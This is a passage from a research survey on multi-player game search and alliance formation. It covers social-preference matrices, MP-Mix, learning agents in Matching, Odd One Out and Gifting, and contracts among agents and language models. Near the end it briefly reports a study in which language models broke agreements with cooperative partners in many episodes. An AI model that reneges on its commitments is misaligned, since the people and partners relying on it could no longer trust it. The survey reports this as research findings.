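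In a zero-sum game, adding the same number to every entry in Ben's row adds the same amount to his perceived payoff from every outcome, so his choices stay the same. The row (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which represents hostility to both rivals, is therefore equivalent to (0, 1.5, 0), which represents self-interest. Likewise, (−1, 0, 0) is equivalent to (0, 1, 1), so if Ben wants only to hurt Ann, he behaves as if he were on a team with Cleo. With two players, any attitude short of valuing the opponent as much as oneself is equivalent to self-interest, which is one reason chess programs can work without modelling these attitudes. With three players, Ben's choices can still depend on how much more he values one rival than the other.

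General kindness helps Ann little, for the same reason. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. Most gave a stranger's payoff positive weight but gave their own roughly nine times as much. Suppose Ben values Ann's and Cleo's payoffs at a ninth of his own. At c he compares (6, 4, 0) with (1, 4, 5). He gets 4 from either leaf, and Ann and Cleo get 6 between them, so he is still indifferent.

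A row of weights also leaves out some of what people care about. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for how people value a pair of payoffs, and the one they selected included a dislike of unequal outcomes. People minded being ahead more than being behind. A row of weights can't represent this dislike because it multiplies each player's payoff by a fixed number, whatever the others receive.

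### Socially Oriented Search

*Modeling Social Preferences in Multi-player Games* (Wilson, Zuckerman and Nau, 2011) adds the social-range matrix to game-tree search in an algorithm called Socially Oriented Search (SOS). SOS works like max^n, except that it multiplies the payoff vector at each leaf by the matrix to get each player's perceived payoff. Each player then takes the branch with their own highest perceived payoff.

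In the worked tree, suppose Ann's row is (1, 0.5, 0), Ben's is (0.5, 1, 0) and Cleo's is (0, 0, 1). Ann and Ben each give the other's outcome half the weight of their own, and Cleo weighs only her own.

| Ann's move | Ben's leaf | Payoffs | Perceived payoffs | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | left | (1, 3, 5) | (2.5, 3.5, 5) | |
| a | right | (6, 3, 1) | (7.5, 6, 1) | ✓ |
| b | left | (6, 4, 0) | (8, 7, 0) | ✓ |
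| b | right | (3, 5, 2) | (5.5, 6.5, 2) | |
| c | left | (6, 4, 0) | (8, 7, 0) | ✓ |
| c | right | (1, 4, 5) | (3, 4.5, 5) | |

Ben now avoids every leaf that is bad for Ann. At b he takes 4 points instead of the 5 he would get at the right-hand leaf, because Ann would lose 3 there. Ann's perceived payoff is 7.5 at a and 8 at both b and c, and Wilson and colleagues have her play b.

Her actual payoff is 6 whichever move she makes, because of Ben's row. Her own row affects only whether she chooses a, which gives Ben 3, or one of the other two moves, which give him 4.

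Whether Ben helps Ann depends on the weight *w* he gives her payoff, assuming he ignores Cleo's. At a and c, his own payoffs tie, so he helps her if *w* is positive. At b, he compares 4 + 6*w* with 5 + 3*w*, so he helps her only if *w* is above a third. If *w* is negative, he chooses as paranoid search predicts, and she should play b.

Both older algorithms are special cases of SOS. With the identity matrix, the perceived payoffs equal the real ones, and SOS is max^n. For paranoid search, the first column holds 1 for Ann and −1 for everyone else, and all other entries are 0. Wilson and colleagues point out that full alpha-beta pruning works for any matrix with only one non-zero column, because each player then wants either to raise or to lower the same number. One example is a game in which Cleo helps Ann and Ben attacks her. Other matrices generally allow only the limited pruning of max^n,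 so modeling the players' motives in more detail usually means searching less deeply.

The weights do not always change the result. If Ann's payoff can vary between 0 and 6 and Ben values it at half his own, his concern for her can shift his perceived payoff by at most 3, which can't overturn his own preference if his payoffs come in steps larger than 3. Wilson and colleagues conclude that social weights matter more when the evaluation function makes finer distinctions. But their proof compares only positions that differ in the moving player's own payoff. Where those payoffs are equal, even a very small weight decides the move, and ties are most common when the evaluation is coarse. In a game scored only by who wins, a kingmaker's choice depends entirely on these weights.

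Wilson and colleagues prove that, if the matrix correctly describes every player's preferences, SOS finds a perceived Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in perceived rather than real payoffs. The proof follows the one for max^n. Like max^n, SOS guarantees Ann nothing if her assumptions are wrong. The theorem also assumes that the players agree about the matrix, because the search uses Ann's estimate of Cleo's row to predict what Ben expects Cleo to do.

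### Inferring what the others want

A program has to estimate each player's row from that player's moves. Wilson and colleagues take the evaluation after a move, subtract the evaluation before it, and divide by the highest score the evaluation function can give. The player's estimated row is the average of these scaled changes over their last *k* moves. For example, suppose scores go up to 10, *k* = 2, and Ben's last two moves changed the players' scores by (−2, 1, 0) and (−4, 1, 1). His estimated row is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.05), so the program models him as caring more about hurting Ann than about helping himself.

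Wilson (2011) notes in *Improving Game-tree Search by Incorporating Error Propagation and Social Orientations* that a larger *k* gives more evidence but takes longer to reflect a change in a player's behavior. If Ben has helped Ann five times and then starts attacking her with moves that hurt her as much as the earlier ones helped, the average over his last five moves stays positive until his third attack.

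The rule also ignores the player's other options. If Ben takes the right-hand leaf at b, Ann does badly, but any weight on her below a third, including zero, would have led him to take it. His choice at c is more informative because it doesn't affect his own payoff. Even there, he may take the right-hand leaf because he dislikes Ann or because he likes Cleo.

Stanley and colleagues' model compares the chosen option with the rejected one. It starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. After every choice, it raises the probability of the sets that made that choice likely and lowers the probability of the others. It matched people's predictions of one another's choices more closely than over 15,000 models that sorted people into distinct types.

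Game programs have mostly worked with types, which are candidate descriptions of an opponent. Soft-max^n, which keeps several possible outcomes when an opponent's preferences are unknown, can start with a list of these descriptions. It treats one outcome as better for the opponent only if that holds under every description on the list. When the opponent makes a move that a description rules out, the program removes that description, and its predictions become more specific.

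Sturtevant and Bowling tried this over 900 hands of three-player Spades with three types of opponent. One took as many tricks as possible, another avoided extra tricks, and the third made its own bid and then tried to make its rivals miss theirs. The program ruled out the first two types in 103 and 106 hands, but the third in only 51, because it often played like one of the others. The method can also break down against a person who fits none of the descriptions, since that person may eventually contradict them all and leave the program with no model.

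*Prob-Maxn* (Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2006) introduced prob-max^n, which instead gives each candidate evaluation function a probability. The algorithm assumes that a player following a given function usually picks the best move but occasionally picks at random. At each node, it calculates how likely each move is and passes up the average result, weighted by those probabilities.

A row of social weights can serve as a candidate. Suppose there are no random moves and Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to give her payoff a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Her expected payoff is 3.5 from a, 4.5 from b and 3.5 from c, so she should play b. Move b is best unless she is certain that Ben is friendly, because his hostility lowers her payoff less after b than after the other moves.

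In Spades, this caution helped a program that avoided extra tricks. The program won 44.0% of games against trick-maximising rivals when both sides were wrong about each other. Against the same rivals, it won 53.5% with soft-max^n and 59.8% with prob-max^n, the latter about the same as the 59.0% it had won with a correct model of them.

Sturtevant and colleagues then let prob-max^n update its probabilities during play. By the end of a match, it favoured the right description for 98.8% of the opponents who maximised tricks, and for 67% of those who avoided extra tricks and wrongly expected others to maximise theirs. This learning made no significant difference to how often the program won. Most of prob-max^n's benefit had already come from not treating a wrong description of its opponents as certain. Sturtevant and colleagues suspect that the program was already playing too well against these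 opponents to gain much more.

### The Quoridor tests

Wilson and colleagues tested SOS on four-player Quoridor. Each player starts in the middle of one side of a nine-by-nine board and tries to be the first to reach the opposite side. On each turn, a player either moves one square or places one of five walls, which can lengthen a rival's path but cannot block it entirely. Since a wall can slow one rival without slowing another, players have many chances to take sides.

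In the first tests, the searching program faced three opponents that had randomly chosen social weights and looked only one move ahead. Max^n, paranoid search and two versions of SOS each played 500 games at every search depth from two to six, against the same opponents and from the same seats. One version of SOS was given the opponents' weights, while the other started from the identity matrix and estimated the weights from each player's last five moves. Beyond depth two, both versions won significantly more games than max^n and paranoid search, and the version that estimated the weights did about as well as the one that was given them.

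SOS then played against two random opponents and either a max^n or a paranoid player, for 500 games at each depth from two to five. With the correct matrix, it won significantly more games than either rival. When it had to learn the matrix, two of the eight comparisons were not significant, at depth four against max^n and at depth three against paranoid search. Wilson and colleagues show the numbers of wins only in bar charts, so it is easier to tell which program did better than by how much.

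These opponents suited the algorithm very well. They chose their moves by the same kind of weighted sum that SOS uses to predict them, so the version given their weights had almost a description of how they worked. The matrix would be a worse fit for a person who bluffs, bears a grudge over one particular wall or helps whoever is behind. The opponents were also weak because they looked only one move ahead, so SOS was never tested against three opponents who planned as far ahead as it did.

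Their weights also stayed the same throughout each game. Wilson and colleagues describe SOS as more effective against players whose relationships change, but they left it to future work to test SOS against players who change their orientation during a game. The results therefore show that a program can discover and use fixed likes and dislikes, but not that it can adapt when an ally becomes hostile.

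The evaluation function makes the weights harder to interpret, because each player's score improved both when their own path to the goal got shorter and when their rivals' paths got longer. Suppose the score is the sum of the rivals' distances minus the player's own. If Ben gives his own score a weight of 1 and Ann's a weight of 0.5, he still gains when her path grows by a step, because his score rises by 1 and hers falls by 1. His positive weight for Ann in the matrix therefore weakens his incentive to slow her down but doesn't remove it.

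The same assumption may help explain why such a simple learning rule did so well. A player who just walks one step towards the goal raises their own score by 1 and lowers each rival's by 1, so the rule records them as hostile to everybody. This misdescribes their attitude but still predicts their moves well, because when a player has a weight of 1 on their own score and −1 on each of the other three, the rivals' distances cancel out and the player wants only to shorten their own path.

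### Predicting others and caring about them

In the matrix that Ann's search uses, her own row is her decision about how to treat Ben, and Ben's row is her forecast of how he will treat her. Ann can be wrong only about Ben's row, although the algorithm handles both rows in the same way.

Wilson and colleagues do not say which row the searching player used for itself in Quoridor. They give the root player a selfish row when describing paranoid search, but in their worked example the root player gives player 2 a weight of one half. Since they counted wins, a selfish row would be the natural choice, and the advantage over max^n would then come entirely from better prediction. With any other row, the program would have been pursuing something besides its own success. In the last set of games, the learning version began with a random matrix. If that matrix included its own row, the program would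 have started some games by trying to help a rival.

Prob-max^n chooses its own move by its true payoff. It uses a model of itself, representing what the other players may believe about it, only when it predicts their moves.

A program can also benefit from other players' generosity while maximising only its own score. *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues) describes a program for a two-player game in which one player offers a trade of coloured tiles and the other accepts or refuses. From 192 games between people, the program learned how much those receiving offers cared about their own gain, the joint gain and doing better than the proposer. It then made the offer with the highest expected value for itself. Over 21 games it scored 2,880, compared with 2,440 for human proposers and 2,100 for a program that made the equilibrium offer. In one game, the program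 would have scored 45 and the other player 170 without a trade. The program proposed a trade that changed these scores to 70 and 150, and the other player accepted.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varied agents' prediction of a partner separately from their concern for its payoff. The agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent gave its partner's payoff a weight of λ and its own a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0, learning to predict the partner did not produce cooperation. When both agents had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating.

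An agent that gave weight to its partner's payoff was exploited when the partner did not do the same. At λ = 0.5, the agent values cooperating with a defector at 2.5 (half its own payoff of 0 plus half the partner's payoff of 5), but values defecting at only 1. So it keeps cooperating and gets nothing, even when it correctly predicts that the partner will defect.

People usually protect themselves by making their goodwill depend on how others treat them. Cheng (2014), in *Agent Modeling in Stochastic Repeated Games*, argues that this makes a fixed orientation inadequate for repeated games, and instead measures how an agent's treatment of its partner changes with the partner's orientation. These measurements closely predicted how well student-written programs scored against one another in tournaments of two-player games.

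SOS has no such link between one player's row and another's. Its learning rule can revise the matrix between turns, but the weights stay fixed throughout each search. If Ann considers placing a wall in front of Ben, the search counts the steps he loses, then predicts his later moves as though his attitude toward her had not changed.

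## Search that changes when one player pulls ahead

Players often change how they treat one another because the score has changed. Many multi-player games reward only the winner, so second place is worth no more than last. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all follow max^n in such a game, each raising their own score, and Cleo gets far ahead. Ann and Ben can keep improving their own positions and still lose. They may do better by holding Cleo back, even if this lowers their own scores, and Cleo should expect them to try. Paranoid search now fits Cleo's situation better than max^n does, but neither method would lead Ann to target Cleo in particular.

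People do turn on leaders. Economists call it sabotage when a competitor gives something up to damage a rival's chances, and *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the research on it. In experiments with three-person contests, players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. Players also worked less hard early on because they expected this. An older example is the truel, a shooting contest between three people. The best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two may both aim at that person first.

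### How MP-Mix chooses a search

Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009), in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, proposed an algorithm called MP-Mix, which chooses between three kinds of search before every move:

1. It evaluates the current position for each player and ranks the players by score.
2. It subtracts the second-highest score from the highest to get the size of the lead.
3. If the root player is ahead by at least a set amount, the defensive threshold, it runs paranoid search.
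4. If someone else is ahead by at least the offensive threshold, it runs directed offensive search against that player.
5. Otherwise it runs max^n.

Directed offensive search predicts the other players' moves as max^n does, but on the root player's own turns it picks the move that leaves the target with the lowest payoff. Suppose Ann uses it against Ben in the earlier worked tree. Ben can get 3 at a, 5 at b and 4 at c, so Ann plays a. With ties broken to the left, the result is (1, 3, 5). Under max^n, she would have played c, for (6, 4, 0). Switching to directed offensive search therefore lowers Ann's payoff by 5 and Ben's by 1, and raises Cleo's by 5.

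MP-Mix measures only the gap between the top two players. If Ann and Ben are level with each other and far ahead of Cleo, the gap is small, so Cleo plays max^n. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that Cleo doesn't need to attack yet, because the two leaders will weaken each other while she catches up.

The two thresholds set how large a lead must be before the program changes its search strategy. If both are higher than any possible lead, MP-Mix is identical to max^n. If the defensive threshold is 0, it uses paranoid search whenever it is ahead.

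Once MP-Mix has chosen a search, it uses the same assumption about the other players throughout the tree, so it cannot account for them turning against it after a move that puts it far ahead. The people in the contest experiments seem to have expected this reaction, since they held back early on.

### Results in Hearts

A Hearts tournament continues until someone reaches 100 penalty points, and the player with the fewest then wins. If Cleo is far ahead, the others gain by making her take points. If Ben is close to 100 and Cleo is winning, Ann may take points herself to stop Ben from ending the tournament. Because the programs could not see their opponents' cards, they dealt the unseen cards at random many times, searched each deal and played the card that these searches chose most often.

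Zuckerman and colleagues first tested defence by itself. They played MP-Mix against two paranoid programs and one max^n program, running 800 tournaments at each setting of the defensive threshold. MP-Mix came second with thresholds of 0 and 5. From 10 upwards it won more often than any rival, and at 25 it finished 6 percentage points ahead of the best one. When max^n took MP-Mix's place against the same opponents, it finished 5 points behind the best rival, and paranoid search finished 11 points behind.

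They then ran 1,200 tournaments with the threshold still at 25 and all four seats filled at random from five programs. MP-Mix won 43% of the time, max^n 38% and paranoid search 34%. A program that followed a simple rule won 12%, and one that played at random won 1%. The average for a seat in a four-player game is 25%, and all three search programs exceeded it partly because the other two programs were weak. Offence was still switched off, so the 43% measures only the benefit of becoming paranoid when ahead.

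The last Hearts experiment tested offence and defence separately. Each program in the table below played 500 tournaments against three max^n programs. Both thresholds were 20 in the programs that used them.

| Program in the fourth seat | When far behind | When far ahead | Tournaments won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MP-Mix | attacks the leader | paranoid | just over 32% |
| Defence only | max^n | paranoid | 28% |
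| Max^n | max^n | max^n | about 23% |
| Paranoid | paranoid | paranoid | just over 20% |
| Offence only | attacks the leader | max^n | 16% |

The max^n program was playing three copies of itself, so its true win rate was 25% and the two-point shortfall was luck. The four-point difference between full MP-Mix and the defence-only version could also be luck. Full MP-Mix's advantage over max^n and the offence-only version's poor result are both large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

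It is odd that defence helped here, because the three opponents were max^n programs and the paranoid assumption was therefore false whenever MP-Mix used it. As in Cohen-Solal's comparison, paranoid search may have made up for this by searching deeper within the limit of 50,000 positions per search that applied to every program. Caution may also suit a player who is already winning. In either case, the benefit would not come from predicting the opponents correctly.

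### Who pays for stopping the leader

Zuckerman and colleagues explain the 16% by the disadvantage of attacking. A player who attacks the leader weakens its own position, while the other two carry on towards winning and share the benefit of the attack without weakening theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can discourage trailing players from attacking. Suppose Cleo has a 60% chance of winning and Ann and Ben have 20% each. An attack by Ann takes 20 percentage points from Cleo, which Ann and Ben would split equally if attacking didn't use up Ann's turn. Losing the turn shifts 12 points from Ann to Ben, so she ends up with 18% and he ends up with 42%. If an attack by Ben works the same way and the effects add up, their chances of winning are as follows, with Ann's first.

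| | Ben attacks Cleo | Ben leaves Cleo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann attacks Cleo | 40%, 40% | 18%, 42% |
| Ann leaves Cleo alone | 42%, 18% | 20%, 20% |

Ann is 2 points better off leaving Cleo alone whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So neither attacks, and each has a 20% chance instead of the 40% they would have if both attacked. This is an alliance dilemma, with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

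More players make the problem worse. If an attack takes *d* points from the leader, the *n* − 1 trailing players share them equally, and attacking costs *c*, then it is worth attacking only if

*d* / (*n* − 1) > *c*

The attacker gains everything the leader loses in a two-player game, but only a fifth of it in a six-player game. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, reaches a similar conclusion about lobbying. He calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because damaging one competitor also helps all the others.

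The Hearts experiment was an especially hard test for offence because the three max^n opponents would never join an attack on the leader. If other trailing players also attacked, they would share the sacrifice and the leader would fall further.

What a program sacrifices by attacking cannot be the whole explanation, though. Full MP-Mix attacks under the same conditions as the offence-only version and makes the same sacrifices, but it won twice as often. The only difference is that full MP-Mix switches to paranoid search when it is well ahead. That switch added 5 percentage points to the win rate of a program that never attacked, and 16 to that of a program that did. Zuckerman and colleagues do not explain why it helped the attacking program more. One possibility is that attacks bring the leader down and give the attacker a lead later on, which the offence-only version then fails to protect.

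### Weighing several alliances at once

An earlier program, comixer, moves gradually between defence and attack. Lorenz and Tscheuschner designed it for four-player chess, a free-for-all on a cross-shaped board (*Player Modeling, Search Algorithms and Strategies in Multi-player Games*, 2006). Their first attempt at modelling alliances assumed a fixed pattern of who would unite against whom, and skipped moves that did not fit. It lost to paranoid search by 8⅙ points to 87⅚ over 96 games.

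Comixer starts with a shallow search to estimate each player's share of the total strength on the board, and makes the strongest rival its target. It then evaluates each of its moves under several alliances: everyone else against Comixer, everyone else against the target and, if all four players remain, the two pairings that put Comixer and the target on opposite sides. Each alliance turns the game into a two-sided one, so alpha-beta pruning works in full. A move's final score is a weighted average of its scores under these alliances.

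The weights depend on how far ahead the leader is. When three players are left and the target holds a third of the strength, comixer gives 90% of the weight to an alliance of everyone against itself and 10% to an alliance of everyone against the target. As the target's share grows towards a half, the weight shifts steadily to the alliance against the target. When comixer is the strongest player, it gives 80% to 90% of the weight to the alliance against itself.

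Comixer beat paranoid search by 58⅓ points to 37⅔ over 96 games with about the same thinking time, although the paranoid program searched several moves deeper. Comixer's 61% share of the points fell short of the 64% Lorenz and Tscheuschner required to rule out chance, so comixer may not be the stronger program.

Their other matches show that attacking is also risky because expected help may not arrive. Paranoid search beat max^n by 86 points to 10, and by 88 to 8 when both searched to the same depth, so it did not win because pruning let it search deeper. In one of Lorenz and Tscheuschner's examples, a max^n player puts its queen in danger to attack East because it expects West to join in and finish East off. A max^n player in West's seat would join in, but a paranoid one refuses because it assumes North will defend East, and the attacker loses its queen for nothing.

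### Risk and Opponent Impact

Risk is a war game on a map of 42 territories, and a player wins by conquering all of them. A turn can consist of so many different attacks that Zuckerman and colleagues had their programs consider only the three most promising plans at each point. In the first experiment, two copies each of MP-Mix, max^n and paranoid search played 750 games, again with offence switched off. MP-Mix won 43%, paranoid search 30% and max^n 27%, compared with 33% each if the programs were equally good. The 43% comes from the best of the defensive thresholds they tried, so it is slightly inflated, but the margin is wide.

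The second experiment switched offence on and added three programs that came with the computer version of Risk. Full MP-Mix won 27% of 750 games, compared with 20% for the strongest of those three, 19% for max^n and 17% for paranoid search. The average win rate across the six programs was just under 17%. No experiment tested offence by itself in Risk.

MP-Mix's advantage was larger in Risk than in Hearts, and Zuckerman and colleagues attribute this to how much players can affect each other. They measure this with Opponent Impact, the share of positions in which a player has a move that lowers a rival's score under the evaluation function. In Bingo, Opponent Impact is 0, because nobody can affect anyone else's card. They put it at 1 in Go Fish, a card game in which players ask each other for cards. Opponent Impact can also change within a game. In backgammon, players can hit each other's pieces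 until the two sides have passed, and then they only race.

Opponent Impact was estimated by checking at each turn whether the available moves led to at least two different scores for some opponent. In Hearts, this was true of 4% of positions when the program looked one move ahead and 8% when it looked two ahead. The figure rose at greater depths but never passed 40%. In Risk, it was 83% at one move ahead and 89% at nine. The overall estimates were about 0.35 for Hearts and about 0.85 for Risk.

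Opponent Impact is useful to know before choosing a game to test agents that model each other. If it is close to 0, players barely affect each other, and a program can score well without any opponent model. But a high value does not guarantee a good test, because it does not reflect how much a move hurts a rival, how much it sets back the player who makes it, or whether a player can single out one rival. If every harmful move hurts all rivals equally, players do not have to choose sides.

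The value also depends on the evaluation function. In the Quoridor tests of Socially Oriented Search, a step towards the goal lowered every rival's score, so nearly every position would count, even if no player had walls left.

Results from two games cannot establish that Opponent Impact makes MP-Mix effective. Any property that is higher in Risk than in Hearts would fit the results equally well, and the games also differ in the number of players, hidden cards and dice. The two 43% figures also came from different mixtures of opponents. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that players in Risk have more chances to act against the leader, but both figures come from programs with offence switched off, so extra chances to attack cannot have helped MP-Mix there.

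In *The MP-MIX Algorithm* (2011), Zuckerman and Felner added Quoridor and found that MP-Mix significantly outperformed max^n and paranoid search in various settings in all three games. In 2026, Cohen-Solal still considered it an open question whether the degree of interaction between players affects how well search algorithms perform, and planned a search that would adapt to that degree during play if it does. Researchers could test the link more directly by varying a single rule, such as the number of walls each Quoridor player receives, and checking whether MP-Mix's advantage grows with the number of walls.

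## Why learning agents fail to form alliances

In the earlier example of an attack on the leader, Ann and Ben would each double their chance of winning by attacking Cleo together, yet each does better by leaving the attack to the other. A programmer can tell a search to attack, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn what to do by trying out moves, often in self-play, and gradually making the ones that earn more reward more likely. Hughes and colleagues tested whether such agents discover alliances in small zero-sum games, and found that the agents became less likely to form them as they trained.

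### Social dilemmas inside zero-sum games

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so both prefer mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
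- T > R or P > S, so at least one of them has a motive to defect.

If T > R, the motive to defect is greed, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. If P > S, the motive is fear, because cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both. A dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S as well, so that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

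A two-player zero-sum game cannot meet these conditions, because mutual cooperation would have to make both players better off and their total payoff is fixed. With three players, two can both gain while the third loses. Hughes and colleagues therefore hold one player's policy (the rule by which an agent picks its moves) fixed and examine the game that remains for the other two. If that game is a social dilemma, the original game contains an alliance dilemma.

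One experiment used 1,000 random three-player games to estimate how often two players face a social dilemma when the third follows a fixed policy. In each game, the players choose between two actions. Everyone gets 1/3 if all three choose the same action. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on the action, and the other two split the rest. The experiment tried 11 fixed policies for one player in each game, from never choosing the first action to always choosing it. In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies left the other two in a social dilemma. In 12% of those, or about 65 games, the dilemma was strict.

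Dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was more predictable. The 54% is the share of games in which a stubborn player could create a dilemma, whether or not that player would want to, and it applies only to this family of games.

### Matching and Odd One Out

Two games from this family are simple enough to play with coins. Ann, Ben and Cleo each show heads or tails, and they get 1/3 each if all three agree. In Matching, a player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and those two get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, the player who differs gets 1 and the others get nothing. If Cleo always shows heads, Ann and Ben face these payoffs, with Ann's first:

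| Ann | Ben | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| heads | tails | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| tails | heads | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| tails | tails | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

In Matching, when Cleo shows heads, Ann and Ben should both show tails, which makes Cleo the odd player and earns Ann and Ben 1/2 each. Fear discourages this, because a player who shows tails alone gets nothing. If Ben shows tails with probability *y*, Ann earns *y*/2 on average from tails and *y*/2 + (1 − *y*)/3 from heads. Heads is better for her unless Ben is certain to show tails.

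Hughes and colleagues studied learners that shift their probabilities step by step towards the action that currently gives the higher payoff. From every starting point except the perfect alliance, both learners ended up showing heads, which gave them and Cleo 1/3 each. The alliance would have left Cleo with nothing.

In Odd One Out, the motive is greed. Ann and Ben get 1/3 each if both show heads, but either could get 1 by switching to tails. If both switch, Cleo wins everything. Suppose each independently shows heads with probability *p*. Both do so with probability *p*², and together they get 2/3. Exactly one does so with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and together they get 1. Their average joint payoff is

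(2/3)*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − (4/3)*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 3/4, where it equals 3/4, or 3/8 each, so the best policy they can both follow is to match Cleo three quarters of the time. If they could take turns showing tails, they would win every round between them and average 1/2 each, which is why this dilemma is not strict.

The learners do much worse. If Ben shows heads with probability *y*, heads earns Ann *y*/3 and tails earns her *y*, so she always gains by showing heads less often. The same is true for Ben. Both therefore tend towards never showing heads, which gives them nothing and Cleo everything. Small differences in starting point or learning speed can lead to very different paths. As one learner stops showing heads, the other has less to gain from stopping too.

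When all three players learn Odd One Out, two of them settle on opposite actions and the third copies one of them. The third player cannot win with either action. Its choice only decides which of the other two wins, like the kingmaker's choice in Nim.

### Gifting

The same failure appears in a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a payoff of 1, and tied winners share it.

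Suppose Cleo discards everything, and Ann and Ben each have one chance to give the other a chip. If both give, they tie for first place and get 1/2 each. If neither gives, nobody has any chips and all three players get 1/3 each. If only Ann gives, Ben wins outright and she gets nothing, so both players have reason not to give, out of greed as well as fear.

In the full game, always discarding is an equilibrium, and three independent learners soon reached it. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied the actions of one of the other two. The copied learner began to give chips to the program, and the two shared first place. So a learner could form an alliance with a partner that was already reliable, but two learners could not become reliable partners for each other.

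### Contracts that the game enforces

To remedy this, Hughes and colleagues let agents sign contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it promised in return. If two agents made matching offers, the contract became binding and the game blocked any move that would break it. The agents learned to make offers the same way they learned to play, from the game's rewards.

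When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared first place and excluded the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, so their rewards fluctuated, but they discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts. Across 50 games played after training, players who signed more gifting contracts tended to finish with more chips.

In a second version, an agent that signed a contract received a penalty of −1 if it did not do what it had promised within six time steps. This version was harder to learn because agents that still move at random break most of their contracts, so they learn to avoid signing contracts before they learn to keep them. Hughes and colleagues got around this by picking random contracts during training and making each agent offer the chosen one with probability at least one half.

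The agents first signed contracts to discard chips, which only committed them to what they were already doing. Later they signed contracts to exchange chips, and two of them got 1/2 each while the third got nothing. They still gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts did, probably because they sometimes broke their promises.

### What binding contracts leave unsolved

With binding contracts, Ann no longer has to judge whether Ben will keep his word, which was the whole difficulty in Gifting. She still has to find a partner and agree on a deal, and the agents learned to do this. But the designers supplied the language of the deals and enforced them, whereas the rules of games like Risk and Diplomacy don't enforce promises. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that binding agreements that cover every eventuality make trust trivial.

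Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) object in *Get It in Writing* that contracts over actions work only if the actions themselves leave every signatory better off. In one of their games, agents eat apples that grow only while somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so no agent would sign a contract to do it. The contracts the paper proposes let agents transfer reward instead, so the apple-eaters can give some of theirs to the cleaner.

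In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, both get −1.5 if only one defects, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the full state of the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes total reward. The agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused.

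This result does not help with alliances in a zero-sum game. Every outcome in such a game has the same total payoff, so the theorem is true however the players behave. Any agent can also veto a contract, and Cleo would veto one that let Ann and Ben gain at her expense.

Language models can negotiate contracts without special training, which makes it easier to see how much cooperation depends on enforcement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, each with two or three players. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism to support cooperation, 0.59 when they played the same partners repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could propose, vote on and sign enforceable payment contracts. Refusing the contract and defecting was still an equilibrium,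 so contracts made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also found that enforced contracts can help. Two models had to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square, and each had too few colours to cross some boards alone. They could negotiate which squares each would supply chips for. A program then carried out the agreement, or another model read the negotiation and decided what the agreement covered. These contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

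Without enforcement, models often break their agreements. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices and spoiled stock. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Telling them not to break contracts, or adding incentives like those an institution might provide, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned significantly less.

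### Training agents that are unsure who their friends are

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to produce alliances without contracts by changing agents' rewards during training, a method known as RUSP. At the start of each episode, RUSP divides the agents into random groups, some with only one member. Members of a group share one another's rewards in random proportions. This is equivalent to drawing a new social-range matrix with no negative entries.

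Each agent sees a version of this matrix with random noise added. The amount of noise differs for every observer and every pair of players, and each agent knows how noisy its own information is. Ann may therefore know that she and Ben share rewards while Ben can barely tell. His best evidence is how she treats him, so he has a reason to learn to respond to her behaviour. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so each agent again received only its own reward.

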